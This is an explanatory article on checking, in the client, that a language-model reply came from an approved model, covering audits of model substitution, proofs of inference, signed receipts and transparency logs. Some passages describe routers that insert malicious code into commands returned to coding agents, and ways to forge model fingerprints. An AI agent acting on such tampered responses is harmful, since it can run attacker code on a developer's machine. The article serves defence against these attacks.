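# Checking cryptographic proofs of model outputs in the client before display

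## Why a client would check where a reply came from

A person who pays for a commercial language model picks it by name, sends a prompt over the internet and gets text back. Nothing in the text shows which model wrote it. One way to address this is to check in the client, the program on the user's side (an app, a browser page or a software library). The client can hold a reply back until it has verified evidence that the reply came from a model on an approved list. Most of that evidence has to come from the provider, which runs the model and returns the reply. Because the provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model, its assurance alone is weak evidence.

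### What can happen on the way

A provider can bill for one model but answer with a cheaper one, such as an older release, a smaller model from the same family, or a model from another company. It can also use the right model but compress it through quantization, which stores each of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. This saves memory but changes the output, sometimes only slightly.

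Many users reach models only through a router, or gateway, which puts many providers behind a single address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router checks the customer's credential, picks an upstream account from a pool, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and counts the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The client's encrypted connection ends at the router, so the prompt and reply both pass through it in plain text. The router's operator can send the request to another model, cut or rewrite the prompt, or edit the reply as it streams through.

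Edited replies matter most for coding agents, programs that let a model run commands on a developer's machine. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a router can change a harmless response before the agent acts on it, even when the provider's model behaves exactly as intended. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such tampering. According to Crosley's summary of the results in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), 9 of 428 routers (about 2 percent) inserted malicious code into the commands they returned, including 1 of the 28 paid routers and 8 of the 400 free ones. No major provider signed the responses that carry such commands, and none of the four agent frameworks in the study checked that a response had arrived intact.

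### What the audits found

Early evidence on substitution comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which compared samples from commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models with samples from Meta's own weights. It tested whether the two sets of text came from the same probability distribution, and found that they did not for 11 of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one service). Quantization, fine-tuning or a watermark could each explain such a result, so these findings are evidence of deviation from the published weights but little evidence of intent.

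In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial intermediaries, or gateways. They sent 55 questions, 12 times each, to 24 models through the developers' official interfaces, and trained a classifier for each model on features such as correctness, length of reasoning and formatting. They then sent the same questions to the gateways, five times each. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97 percent of the official replies. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share it recognised ranged from 97 percent to 13 percent, and three were below 50 percent. These figures describe the gateways only at the time of testing, and a gateway that adds its own instructions to the prompt might confuse the classifier, but harmless additions seem unlikely to explain a drop from 97 percent to 13.

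To look for changed prompts, the same team held 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference early, revised it later, and then asked the model to recall it. At turn 24, GPT-4o passed in all five official runs. Through one gateway, only one of five runs passed. That gateway may have used a weaker model or silently dropped the older part of the conversation. Another gateway charged 62.8 percent more than its published prices implied.

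In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited shadow APIs, their term for services that resell access to closed models on the reseller's own credentials and do not document where requests go. Customers are often in countries that the models' developers do not serve. The team found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, describes how such resellers undercut official prices by abusing free trials, passing requests through unprotected customer-support bots, and sometimes paying with stolen cards.

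Researchers tested three of the 17 services in detail, with eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen queries and compares the answers with a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83 percent) matched a model other than the one on sale, and three more matched the right model poorly. GPT-5 from two of the services matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a local trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 percent of the time. If that rate carries over, it accounts for less than one of the eleven mismatches. Four of the mismatches point to a larger or newer model than the customer ordered, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, so cost-cutting doesn't explain all of them.

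Some endpoints that passed the fingerprint test were still much less accurate than the official ones. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical licensing questions correctly through Google's official interface and about 37 percent through the three resellers, yet the fingerprint matched Gemini-2.5-flash at all three. Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 percentage points lower on competition mathematics at one service, where the fingerprint also matched and the test of Gao and colleagues found no difference on the same problems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues decline to name a cause. The services may have run the right model with a rewritten prompt or a lower reasoning setting, or they may have substituted another model that both tests failed to detect.

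### Why the text alone is weak evidence

A provider that replaces every reply with the output of a much weaker model is fairly easy to catch, but it is harder to catch one that replaces only a tenth of its replies and uses a close relative of the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this second case.

The auditor runs the advertised model locally and feeds it each reply that came back. At every token the model assigns a probability to what actually follows. The surprisal s of the token is the negative logarithm of that probability, H is the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point, and σ² is its variance. Summed over the tokens of the reply, these give a score:

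z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

A reply that the advertised model wrote should have a z near 0. But honest providers choose different temperatures (the setting for how random the output is), add default instructions and penalise repetition, usually without telling anyone. The test therefore fits one temperature to the whole batch to centre the scores on zero, then counts the replies with z above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count exceeds what any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce. For short replies from the model Qwen3.8-27B, that means more than 7 out of 200.

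On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. The table gives the test's power, the probability that it flags a cheating endpoint, when another model answers 10 percent of 200 requests for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers simulated the cheating by mixing in real replies from the substitute models.

| Substitute | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another company's model) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
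| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (sibling of a different design) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release, outside host) | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release, developer's platform) | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The test most often missed substitution by the previous release, an obvious candidate for a quiet swap. On long replies from the developer's platform, its power stayed at or below 0.07 even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. Compression is even harder to detect. On short replies, the test flagged each of the study's eight endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 1.3 percent of audits. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, had already found that none of three methods could reliably detect 8-bit copies of two small open models, Gemma and Mistral. When Mei and colleagues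 calibrated that rank-based test and the one from 2024 to the same range of honest behaviour, both had zero power against 10 percent substitution. Mei and colleagues had developed a rival test and used their own adaptations of the other two, so these results may somewhat understate the power of those tests.

More sensitive tests can raise an alarm even when a provider serves the right model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask endpoints for random numbers and strings, because each model's choices are biased in their own way. Their method caught 30 percent substitution with an average power of 0.85, counting only pairs of models that it could tell apart. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, because of differences in quantization and in the low-level code that runs the model, so a user who gets an alarm still does not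 know whether anyone cheated. Fingerprints can also be forged. The same paper cites GhostPrint, an attack that fine-tunes a weaker model to pass as a stronger one.

Audits will improve in some respects, and they already catch crude fraud without the provider's cooperation. An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 US cents in fees paid to the provider and takes a few minutes of computing. But API-TAIL needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models. Any audit of this kind also needs many requests to reach a verdict on an endpoint, while the client has to decide about the one reply it is about to display. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend protected hardware. When a client is deciding about a single reply, that criticism is right about software-only methods that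 judge the reply by its text.

### The terms of the check

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can hash a model's weights and publish the result as a model commitment, which fixes one exact set of weights. If anyone later swaps the weights, the new hash will not match the published one. The client's approved list holds these commitments, and the client must get the list from somewhere other than the reply it is checking.

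To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. Some processors contain an enclave, which isolates a program from the operator of the machine. An attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software running inside the enclave.

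Proofs need a few more words. A statement is the exact claim that the evidence supports, for example "the weights behind this commitment, given this prompt, produce this reply". A proof of inference is data that lets the client confirm such a statement by mathematics, without running the model again. The verifier is the code in the client that does the confirming:

Verify(commitment, prompt, reply, proof) = accept or reject

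A toy model with two weights, 3 and 5, takes a pair of numbers as its prompt, multiplies each number by the corresponding weight, and adds the results, so the prompt (2, 4) gives the reply 3·2 + 5·4 = 26. The developer has published a commitment c, which is a hash of the two weights together with a long random number. Without the random number, anyone could hash small pairs until one matched. The client sends (2, 4), receives 26 and a proof, and runs Verify(c, (2, 4), 26, proof). The committed weights do give 26 for this prompt, so an honest provider can build a proof that the verifier accepts.

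Now suppose the provider saves money by using the weights 3 and 4. The reply becomes 3·2 + 4·4 = 22. The weights behind c do not turn (2, 4) into 22, so the verifier rejects any proof the provider sends, except with some negligible or stated probability. This property is called soundness. The client runs the check on the prompt it sent and the reply it received, so the check also catches a router that changes 26 into 27 or passes on (2, 5) in place of (2, 4). The guarantee also depends on the hash, because a provider able to find a second set of weights with the same commitment could cheat without breaking the proof system.

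The proof does not record what the provider's machines did. The weights 5 and 4 also turn (2, 4) into 26, and a provider that used them could still prove the statement if it also held the committed weights. The user loses nothing, since the approved model would also have answered 26.

The client never sees the weights. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that its statement is true, which matters to companies whose weights are a trade secret. FlashProve is a proof system of this kind. Zero knowledge limits only what the proof reveals, and replies also leak information about the weights. A second prompt of (1, 0) would return the first weight, 3, and anyone could then work out the second weight from the earlier reply of 26.

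### Three kinds of evidence

A client can request a signature, an attestation or a proof of inference, and each requires the user to trust different people or things. A signature requires trust in the signer. Guan (2026), whose protocol *AEX* adds signatures to model replies, accepts that a dishonest signer's signature proves only that they signed. An attestation, which Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses, requires trust in the maker of the processor, the isolation of the enclave and the software inside it. A proof of inference requires trust in the mathematics, the verifier's code and whoever supplied the commitment on the approved list.

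## The check step by step, from reply to screen

Lantern is an invented chat app for nurses. Its developer has approved one model, here called Heron, and buys access to it from a provider. A nurse types: "How many millilitres of a 50 mg/ml syrup contain 250 mg?" The right answer is 5 ml. Before any answer reaches the screen, Lantern works through this procedure:

1. Load the approved list from a source other than the provider's server.
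2. Send the prompt with a nonce, a fresh random value.
3. Receive the reply and the evidence for it.
4. Rebuild the statement from the prompt it sent and the text it is about to show.
5. Run the verifier.
6. Check freshness, coverage (the part of the reply that the evidence speaks about) and policy (the settings it allows).
7. Show the reply, mark it or withhold it.

The evidence in this example is a proof of inference. Signatures and attestations need most of the same steps.

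### Where the approved list comes from

If Lantern asked the provider's server which model commitment to use, the provider could run a small, cheap model, commit to its weights and send a valid proof against that commitment, and every later step would pass. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong therefore advises business customers to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity.

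A registry entry has to fix more than the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for open models in which a registry publishes, with each release, a commitment to the weights and a hash of every constant outside them, such as rounding shifts and lookup tables. A server that supplied the hash itself could keep the approved weights and change the arithmetic around them. Lantern's entry for Heron should hold both values, along with the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the permitted settings.

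Someone has to decide whether a commitment belongs to Heron. If Heron is an open model, anyone can download the weights, run the published conversion program and recompute both values, so no further trust in the registry is needed. If Heron is closed, only its developer has the weights, and everyone else has to trust the developer that the commitment is Heron's. If the developer also runs the service, a passed check shows that the weights in use today are the ones it committed to at publication, but the developer could have committed to a weaker model from the start.

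An outside evaluator can narrow that gap. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists possible uses of FlashProve, including letting evaluators confirm that the model they test is the model the public gets. An evaluator that demanded proofs during its tests could publish its results next to the commitment without seeing the weights. Another listed use is supporting regulators who allow providers to serve only approved models, and such a regulator could keep its own list of those models. Lantern's developer still has to choose whose list to load, and an entry on any list doesn't guarantee how Heron will behave.

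The list also needs frequent updates. One run of FlashProve's preparation step, in which the provider commits to the weights, covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At a million requests a day, the provider would need a new commitment every 16 days, even if the model had not changed. Each commitment includes a random number that makes the new value look unrelated to the old one, so somebody has to vouch for it again. Song's unreviewed preprint *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a published identifier that also covers the provider's hidden instructions to the model, so each edit to those instructions would also produce a new identifier.

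Entries must also come off the list, for example when a developer retires a model or researchers find a flaw in the proof system. An attacker who controls the network could keep sending Lantern an old list that still includes the withdrawn entry, and the signature on that list would still be valid. To prevent this, Lantern would do what software updaters do and refuse any list that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it saw. A short expiry limits how long an attacker can reuse an old list, but Lantern would also stop verifying replies if it could not reach the list's publisher for a few days.

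### How a transparency log exposes secret changes

The publisher of the list could also cheat by signing a special list for one hospital, with an extra entry for a cheaper model, while everyone else receives the ordinary one. A transparency log, a public append-only record, makes the special list visible.

The log's operator hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains, called the root, which the operator signs. To show that a list is in the log, the operator sends the neighbouring hashes along the path from that list to the root, and the client recomputes the root from them. In a log with 1,048,576 entries, the path has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar set of hashes shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, so the operator cannot delete an entry undetected.

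If Lantern accepts only lists that come with such a path, the special list has to appear in public, where customers, rivals or journalists can find it. A client that skips this check would accept a correctly signed list that exists only for its own user. A bad entry can still do harm before someone notices it, so the log is useful only if people watch it. The operator could also show Lantern one log and everybody else another. Clients can catch this by comparing roots with each other, or by requiring several independent organisations to sign each root.

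Web browsers already rely on this idea. Chrome and Safari reject a website's certificate unless it comes with evidence that the issuer submitted it to public logs. Apple keeps a log of the software that runs in Private Cloud Compute.

### Sending the prompt with a nonce

Lantern draws a random 256-bit nonce and sends it with the prompt. Without a nonce from the client, as Song points out, a provider could send an old reply again together with its old proof. This does no harm when the model always picks its most likely next token, because Heron would give the same reply anyway. Most chat services pick tokens partly at random, and then the nonce has a second use. In Solberg's system, the seed that drives the random choices is a hash of values that the provider cannot freely choose. In outline:

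seed = SHA256(nonce, commitment, SHA256(prompt), settings)

A provider that chose its own seed could generate a hundred replies and send the one it liked best, perhaps one that recommends a partner's product, with a valid proof. Song's design only partly prevents this, because the server adds its own random value. According to the preprint, the proof does not prevent a provider from retrying that value until it likes the result.

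### Rebuilding the statement

The response arrives as a bundle that contains the text, the proof and usually some descriptive fields, such as a model name and token counts. Lantern builds the statement for the verifier from its own copy of the prompt, the nonce it drew, the commitment on its list and the exact text it is about to show. If it relied on the bundle's fields instead, the field meant for display could contain "50 ml" while the field that describes the statement contained "5 ml", with a genuine proof for "5 ml". The verifier would accept, and the nurse would read a dose ten times too large.

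It also has to encode the statement unambiguously. If a program simply joins the parts of a request together, "ab" followed by "c" gives the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc", and a proof for one request would also be accepted for the other. Song's encoding puts the length in front of each part, keeps the exact Unicode characters, and distinguishes a missing field from an empty one. It also keeps control tokens, such as the marker that opens a new turn, separate from ordinary text, so a user cannot create a marker by typing text that looks like one.

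Solberg's statement is about token numbers, so the client runs the tokenizer itself. It also needs the whole sequence, including any system prompt (the instructions a provider puts in front of the user's message). If the provider secretly adds a line such as "prefer the sponsor's brand", the proof is about a different prompt and the client rejects it. Many commercial providers keep their system prompts secret, so they cannot use this approach. Song allows for secret prompts by having the provider commit to them in advance. The client can then check that the hidden prompt has not changed since the provider published the commitment, but it cannot see what the prompt contains.

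A similar problem arises in longer conversations, where a provider could leave out an earlier message. Suppose the nurse first gives a child's weight as 30 kg and then corrects it to 13 kg. A provider that dropped the correction could still produce a valid proof for its reply to the shorter conversation. Lantern would detect this with Solberg's statement, because it uses its own full history as the prompt. In Song's design, part of the history is hidden reasoning that the client cannot read, so each turn ends with an anchor, a hash that covers the previous anchor, the request, the reply and the hidden history. The client must keep the latest anchor it verified, or the provider could resume from an earlier point in the conversation.

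The same matching rule applies outside language models. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) verifies small neural networks that run on cheap sensor devices. Its verifier accepts a result only if the evidence matches the challenge it sent, the expected program, the output it received and any input it supplied. A verifier that skipped one of these comparisons could accept the output of a different model or a result from an earlier run.

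### Running the verifier and reading its answer

The client should treat a reply as verified only if the verifier explicitly returns "accept". A client that also passes replies when no evidence arrives, or when the verifier times out or crashes, would accept everything a cheating provider sends.

That "accept" also depends on the verifier's code being correct. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve comes with a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and that the two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic, which released FlashProve, does not promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code match. A bug in the fast verifier could make Lantern accept a false statement even if the mathematics is sound. Lantern's developer could reduce this risk by running the slow verifier on a sample of replies in the background.

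Solberg's verifier compares the settings and commitments with the registry before it starts on the mathematics, so most bad proofs fail early and waste little of the client's time. A proof that fails only at the last test still requires a full verification. A malicious router could send many of these, so the client should limit how many it will process.

After the verifier accepts a proof, Lantern still has to check which tokens of the reply it covers. Ticong reports that FlashProve's main benchmark proved one generated token per request, although the researchers also tested a mode that checks every token. If the nurse receives a 200-token reply with a proof of only one token, a client that ignores coverage would label the whole reply as Heron's, even though the other 199 tokens could have come from anywhere.

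A reply can also be genuine but incomplete. Suppose Heron generates "5 ml, but ask a pharmacist first if the patient has kidney disease", and the provider cuts the reply after "5 ml". Solberg's statement therefore requires the reply to end with one of the agreed stop tokens or reach the agreed maximum length. Lantern has to set that maximum itself, because a provider that could set it to four tokens could cut off the warning and still meet the requirement.

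In the same way, the client should fix every other setting that affects what a pass means. For instance, at the default thresholds in Song's design, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. Stricter thresholds require more proving work, so the provider has a reason to prefer loose ones.

Finally, Lantern checks that the nonce in the statement matches the one it generated for this request, that it has not already accepted a reply for that nonce, and that its copy of the approved list has not expired.

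### From proved tokens to displayed text

A proof of inference covers a sequence of token numbers, but the nurse sees formatted text on a screen. The app decodes the tokens into characters, turns formatting marks into headings and tables, and makes web addresses clickable. If Lantern verified the tokens but displayed a separate text field from the server, that field could contain different text and the earlier steps would not detect it. Lantern should decode the verified tokens itself, with the tokenizer its list specifies, and format the result with its own code.

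Some gaps remain even then. The proof covers both a link's visible words and its hidden address, but the reader usually sees only the words. Unicode includes characters that reverse the direction of text and letters that look identical to others, so the tokens can look different from what a reader would expect. If the reply contains the address of an image, the proof covers the address but not the picture, which comes from another server that can change it at any time. Lantern could show link addresses in full, remove direction-changing characters and refuse to load remote images in a verified reply.

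If Heron looks up the syrup in a drug database, a proof can show that Heron's input included a certain result when it generated the answer, but Song explicitly leaves the truth of that result out of scope. The first version of the design also excludes text from other models, such as the short summaries of hidden reasoning that some services display. A provider could cover these summaries by committing to the other model separately. Until it does, Lantern should display them outside the marked area, along with any disclaimers or advertisements that the app adds.

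*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) also puts the check at the point of display, but it checks the numbers in a reply against a trusted source of data. The application first retrieves a set of claims, each with an identifier, a subject, a date, a value and a unit. A claim might be that the economy of the Philippines grew by 5.7 percent in 2024. The model attaches a claim's identifier to each number it writes. The renderer, the part of the app that draws the text, then compares the number with the claim under a stated rule. The rule may require an exact match or allow rounding. If it allows rounding to whole numbers, "6" would pass. A number that passes gets a badge, a number that fails gets a warning, and a number without an identifier gets no mark, even if it is correct.

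PCN does not identify the model. If Heron misreads the syrup's label and outputs 5 mg/ml instead of 50, a proof of inference still passes because Heron did produce that number. PCN would flag the number if it carried the identifier of the label's claim. If a cheap model replaces Heron and copies the label correctly, the proof of inference fails, but PCN still gives the number a badge. The developers of an app for nurses might well want both checks.

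In PCN, the renderer works out the status of each number itself and ignores anything in the text that resembles a badge, so a model cannot change a number's status by writing "✓ verified". For a model check, Lantern should likewise draw its own mark in a part of the screen where the reply's content cannot appear. Otherwise a provider could leave out the proof and add a picture of the mark to the reply.

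### Whether to hold, stream or verify in pieces

Holding the whole reply until the check finishes is the safest policy, because the user never sees unverified text, but it is slow. The provider must first generate the proof, and checking a FlashProve proof then takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. That delay might be acceptable for a report that someone reads an hour later, but people are unlikely to tolerate it in a conversation.

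Lantern could instead stream the reply as it arrives, mark it as unverified, and change the mark when the check passes. Song's design suits this, since the provider starts the proof in the background after the reply has ended. But readers act on what they read, so if the check fails half a minute later, the nurse may already have measured the dose. Streaming makes more sense if the app shows text early but blocks actions until the check passes. A coding agent could display a proposed command at once but wait for the check to pass before running it, which would stop the malicious commands that some routers insert.

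The remaining option is to verify the reply in chunks of, say, 50 tokens. The statement for each chunk would have to include the prompt and all the earlier chunks. Otherwise, a provider could reorder proved chunks, drop one, or take one from another conversation. Chunks shorten the wait for the first verified words, but they add work because the model's attention mechanism reads all the earlier text at every new token, and each new proof has to account for that text. A verified chunk can also mislead until the next one arrives, for example if it gives a dose and the warning comes two sentences later. Both Song and Solberg describe proofs of a finished reply, so either system would need changes to support chunks.

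This conflict between speed and safety mainly affects proofs. A client can check an attestation before it sends the prompt and then stream the reply at full speed over an encrypted connection to the software it has checked.

### When a proof is missing or fails

A check can fail for many reasons. The provider may have substituted a model, or a router may have edited the text. The client's tokenizer may be a version behind, or the provider may have moved to a new commitment that is not yet on the list. An honest provider may also sometimes be unable to produce a proof. For example, Solberg's integer version of a model is undefined for inputs that push an intermediate value out of range. With an open model, the client or an auditor can repeat the calculation to confirm that a value went out of range.

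If Lantern rejects bad proofs but shows unproved replies with a small grey label, a cheating provider can stop sending proofs and blame an outage. Lantern therefore has to treat a missing proof at least as strictly as a failed one. But if an ordinary outage makes the app useless, users will look for a way to turn the check off. A reasonable compromise is to retry, then switch to a second provider, and only then offer the unverified text behind a clear warning. Lantern should still block any actions in an unverified reply, such as running a command.

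Counting failures helps separate accidents from cheating. Song sets a target for honest services of at most one missing proof in 2²⁰ replies, or about one in a million. A provider that met this target would be very unlikely to miss even one proof in a thousand requests, so three in a thousand would be grounds for an investigation. This test works only if honest services meet the target in practice.

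A provider can also cheat by refusing to answer. At a non-zero temperature, it can work out the reply as soon as it has the nonce, refuse if it dislikes the result, and wait for the client to try again with a new nonce. To get a reply that Heron gives one time in ten, it would have to refuse nine times on average. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send nonces only under a commitment that obliges the server to answer. With Solberg's formula for the seed, Lantern could also retry with the same nonce, which would produce the same seed and therefore the same reply.

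Lantern should keep the prompt, the nonce, the reply and the failed proof for its developer to examine. They won't convince an outsider that the provider cheated, since anyone can spoil a valid proof by changing a few bytes. They would be stronger evidence if the provider had signed the response.

### Who delivers the verifier

So far Lantern has been an app that its own developer distributes. Many people use chat services through a web page, where the browser downloads the code from the provider at each visit. The provider could send a selected user a verifier that always returns "accept", and the page would look the same. Browsers can compare a script with a hash written into the page, but the provider writes the page too. A verifier delivered this way can still catch an attacker who has taken over the machines that run the model but not the web server, though it offers no protection against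 the provider itself.

A signed app is harder to tamper with. The operating system checks the developer's signature at installation, and the code stays fixed until the next update, so researchers can analyze it. App stores normally send everyone the same version, which makes it difficult to give one person a tampered one. If the developer publishes the source code and anyone can compile it into an identical app, outsiders can also confirm that the app contains the intended verifier. Ideally, the app's developer has no ties to the provider. FlashProve's verifiers are open source, so such a developer could build its own copy.

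People who prefer the browser can install an extension that checks the page's code. Meta released one, Code Verify, for WhatsApp Web in 2022. It compares a hash of the code the browser received with a hash held by another company, Cloudflare, and warns the user if they differ. A chat provider could do the same and record each hash in a transparency log. The user then has to trust whoever makes the extension, which usually updates automatically, and the extension only helps those who install it. A company can avoid much of this by routing all its employees' requests through its own server and running the verifier there.

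### How people read a "verified" mark

Web browsers have long used a small symbol to represent a cryptographic check. The padlock in the address bar meant that the connection was encrypted and that the site had a valid certificate for its address, but not that the site was honest.

Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 people about the padlock and found that 89 percent had misconceptions about its meaning. Only 23 to 44 percent mentioned the padlock when asked to judge whether a site was trustworthy. iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reports that 11 percent of participants in Google's 2021 research understood the icon correctly. This is probably the same survey, since both figures come from Google and add up to 100. Researchers writing for RTÉ found that some people took the padlock to mean that a site was "trustworthy"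 or "genuine". Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral settings symbol, partly because most phishing sites also use encrypted connections.

Many readers would make a similar mistake with a "verified" mark on a chat reply, taking it to mean that the text is correct when it would mean only that Heron wrote it. Solatorio warns of the same problem with PCN, where readers may take a badge on a number as approval of the whole answer.

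Relying on people to notice a missing mark is also risky. In one of several short surveys in *Through the Frosted Glass* (2014), removing the padlock from a screenshot of a genuine website reduced favourable responses from 71 to 48 percent, so almost half were still favourable. In *'SSL?! What on earth is that?'* (2024), a study of smartphone browsing among younger and older adults, many participants said they checked security indicators, yet none of them identified the fake website.

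*SafeKeeper* (2017) reported better results with its browser add-on for a system that protects passwords with enclaves. In its study, 64 people used the add-on to judge 25 websites and were right almost 87 percent of the time. When 20 of them returned for a follow-up, only one had become significantly worse. People can evidently learn to use a well-designed indicator, but these participants had instructions and were looking for the signal. In daily life, nearly 58 percent of them did not usually check whether a connection was secure.

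All of these studies concern websites, so they are indirect evidence about chat apps. They still support withholding an unproved reply over showing it without a mark, at least where a wrong answer could hurt someone. They also suggest that the mark should name what Lantern checked, since "Written by Heron" is harder to misread than "Verified" or a green tick.

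## Signed outputs: AEX receipts and Content Credentials

A provider can sign its replies without special hardware or new mathematics. It hashes the request and the reply, signs the hashes with its private key, and sends the signature with the text, giving the client a signed receipt for the exchange. In a 2026 blog post, meawoppl complained that no major AI company offered such signatures. AEX, a protocol Guan published in March 2026, describes in detail how they could work. Makers of cameras and image generators already sign metadata under a standard called Content Credentials, and their experience shows what goes wrong once signed content circulates.

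### What an AEX receipt contains

Many model services exchange requests and replies as JSON, a text format made of named fields. With AEX, the client adds one field to its request to ask for a receipt, and the service adds one field to its reply. Everything else stays as it was, so existing programs keep working. Guan calls the added object an attestation, although it requires no protected hardware. Its main parts are:

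| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer and key identifier | Who signed, and with which key |
| Request hash | The request the client sent, or the fields it selected |
| Effective request hash (optional) | The request after any declared rewriting |
| Reply hash | The complete reply |
| Output mode | Whether the reply came whole or as a stream |
| Rewriting receipts (optional) | Signatures from intermediaries that changed a message |
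| Nonce (optional) | The client's random value, repeated |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over the rest |

Two programs can write the same JSON differently, for instance with the fields in another order, and the hashes would then differ. AEX therefore converts each message to a standard form before hashing it. In outline:

request hash = SHA256(label, binding rule, selected fields, nonce)

reply hash = SHA256(label, complete reply)

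The two labels differ, so nobody can pass off the hash of a request as the hash of a reply.

The client chooses whether to bind the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. The looser options exist because honest gateways often add something, such as a tracking number. If the client binds only certain fields, the hash also records which of those fields were absent, so a router can't secretly add a temperature setting that the client left out.

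Suppose Lantern, the nurses' app, reaches Heron through a reseller. Lantern's request names the model "Heron", but the reseller changes this to "Heron-mini", which costs half as much, and forwards the request. The provider answers with Heron-mini, as requested, and signs the reply together with a hash of the request it received. Lantern computes the request hash from its own copy, gets a different value and rejects the reply. If the hash had covered only the nurse's message, the two values would have matched. The signed reply would probably still contain the name "Heron-mini", but Lantern would notice the change only if it checked that field.

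A reseller that answers with another company's model cannot produce the provider's signature. If customers' software had required signatures from the original developers, it would have stopped most of the substitution that the audits of shadow APIs found.

Lantern has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept. In AEX, each issuer publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own website. If Lantern accepted any issuer whose keys it could find there, the reseller could sign the reply itself and publish its own key. The approved list for signature checks therefore contains issuers or their keys, rather than the model commitments on Lantern's list for proofs.

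Receipts can also leak private requests. Someone who sees a receipt for a short question can hash likely questions until one matches the hash in the receipt. Guan recommends a nonce partly for this reason. The nonce stops people from spotting the same question in two receipts, but it doesn't prevent guessing, because the receipt includes the nonce and anyone who holds the receipt can add it to their guesses. An app that handles private questions, such as one for nurses, shouldn't publish its receipts.

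### Streams and altered messages

For a streamed reply, AEX links the chunks in a chain of hashes. The chain starts from the request, and each new value depends on the previous one:

chain₀ = SHA256(label, request hash, effective request hash)

chainᵢ = SHA256(chainᵢ₋₁, hash of chunk i and its number i)

The provider signs the final value and attaches the receipt to the last chunk. Suppose the chunks are "5 ml", ", but ask a pharmacist first" and " if the patient has kidney disease". If a router drops the second chunk or swaps the last two, Lantern computes a different final value and the check fails. If the router cuts the stream after "5 ml", the final receipt never arrives.

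The provider can also sign checkpoints during streaming, so Lantern can show verified text before the rest arrives. If the stream breaks off after a checkpoint, the client can confirm that the text up to the checkpoint is genuine and detect that the end is missing. As with any check done in pieces, the verified part can still mislead without the rest.

Some intermediaries have good reasons to change a message. A hospital's gateway might remove patients' names from requests or filter the replies. AEX lets the gateway sign a receipt containing the request's hashes before and after the change. These receipts must form an unbroken chain from the request Lantern sent to the request the provider answered. For replies, the provider signs the original, and the gateway signs the change from the original to the version it delivered. When the gateway changes a reply, AEX rules out checkpoints, because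 they describe the provider's stream, which differs from the one the client receives.

The receipts identify who changed the reply, but not what they changed. Lantern doesn't receive the original, so the receipts look the same whether the gateway removed a patient's name or the warning about kidney disease. Guan states that AEX does not prove an accepted change was correct or reasonable. Lantern should therefore keep a separate, shorter list of the intermediaries it allows to alter replies, and exclude resellers.

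### What a receipt costs and what it proves

Guan built a prototype with a gateway, two proxies and a simulated provider, all on one computer, so no real model or network was involved. It passed 60 automated tests, including some with altered and truncated messages, but nobody has published a second implementation to test it against. In 100 timed runs across five scenarios, the median time to verify a reply ranged from 0.5 milliseconds for a simple one to 1.5 milliseconds for a stream that an intermediary had rewritten. Checking a FlashProve proof takes more than ten thousand times as long. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, although fetching an issuer's keys over the internet could easily take longer than the check itself. The client can store the keys for later replies.

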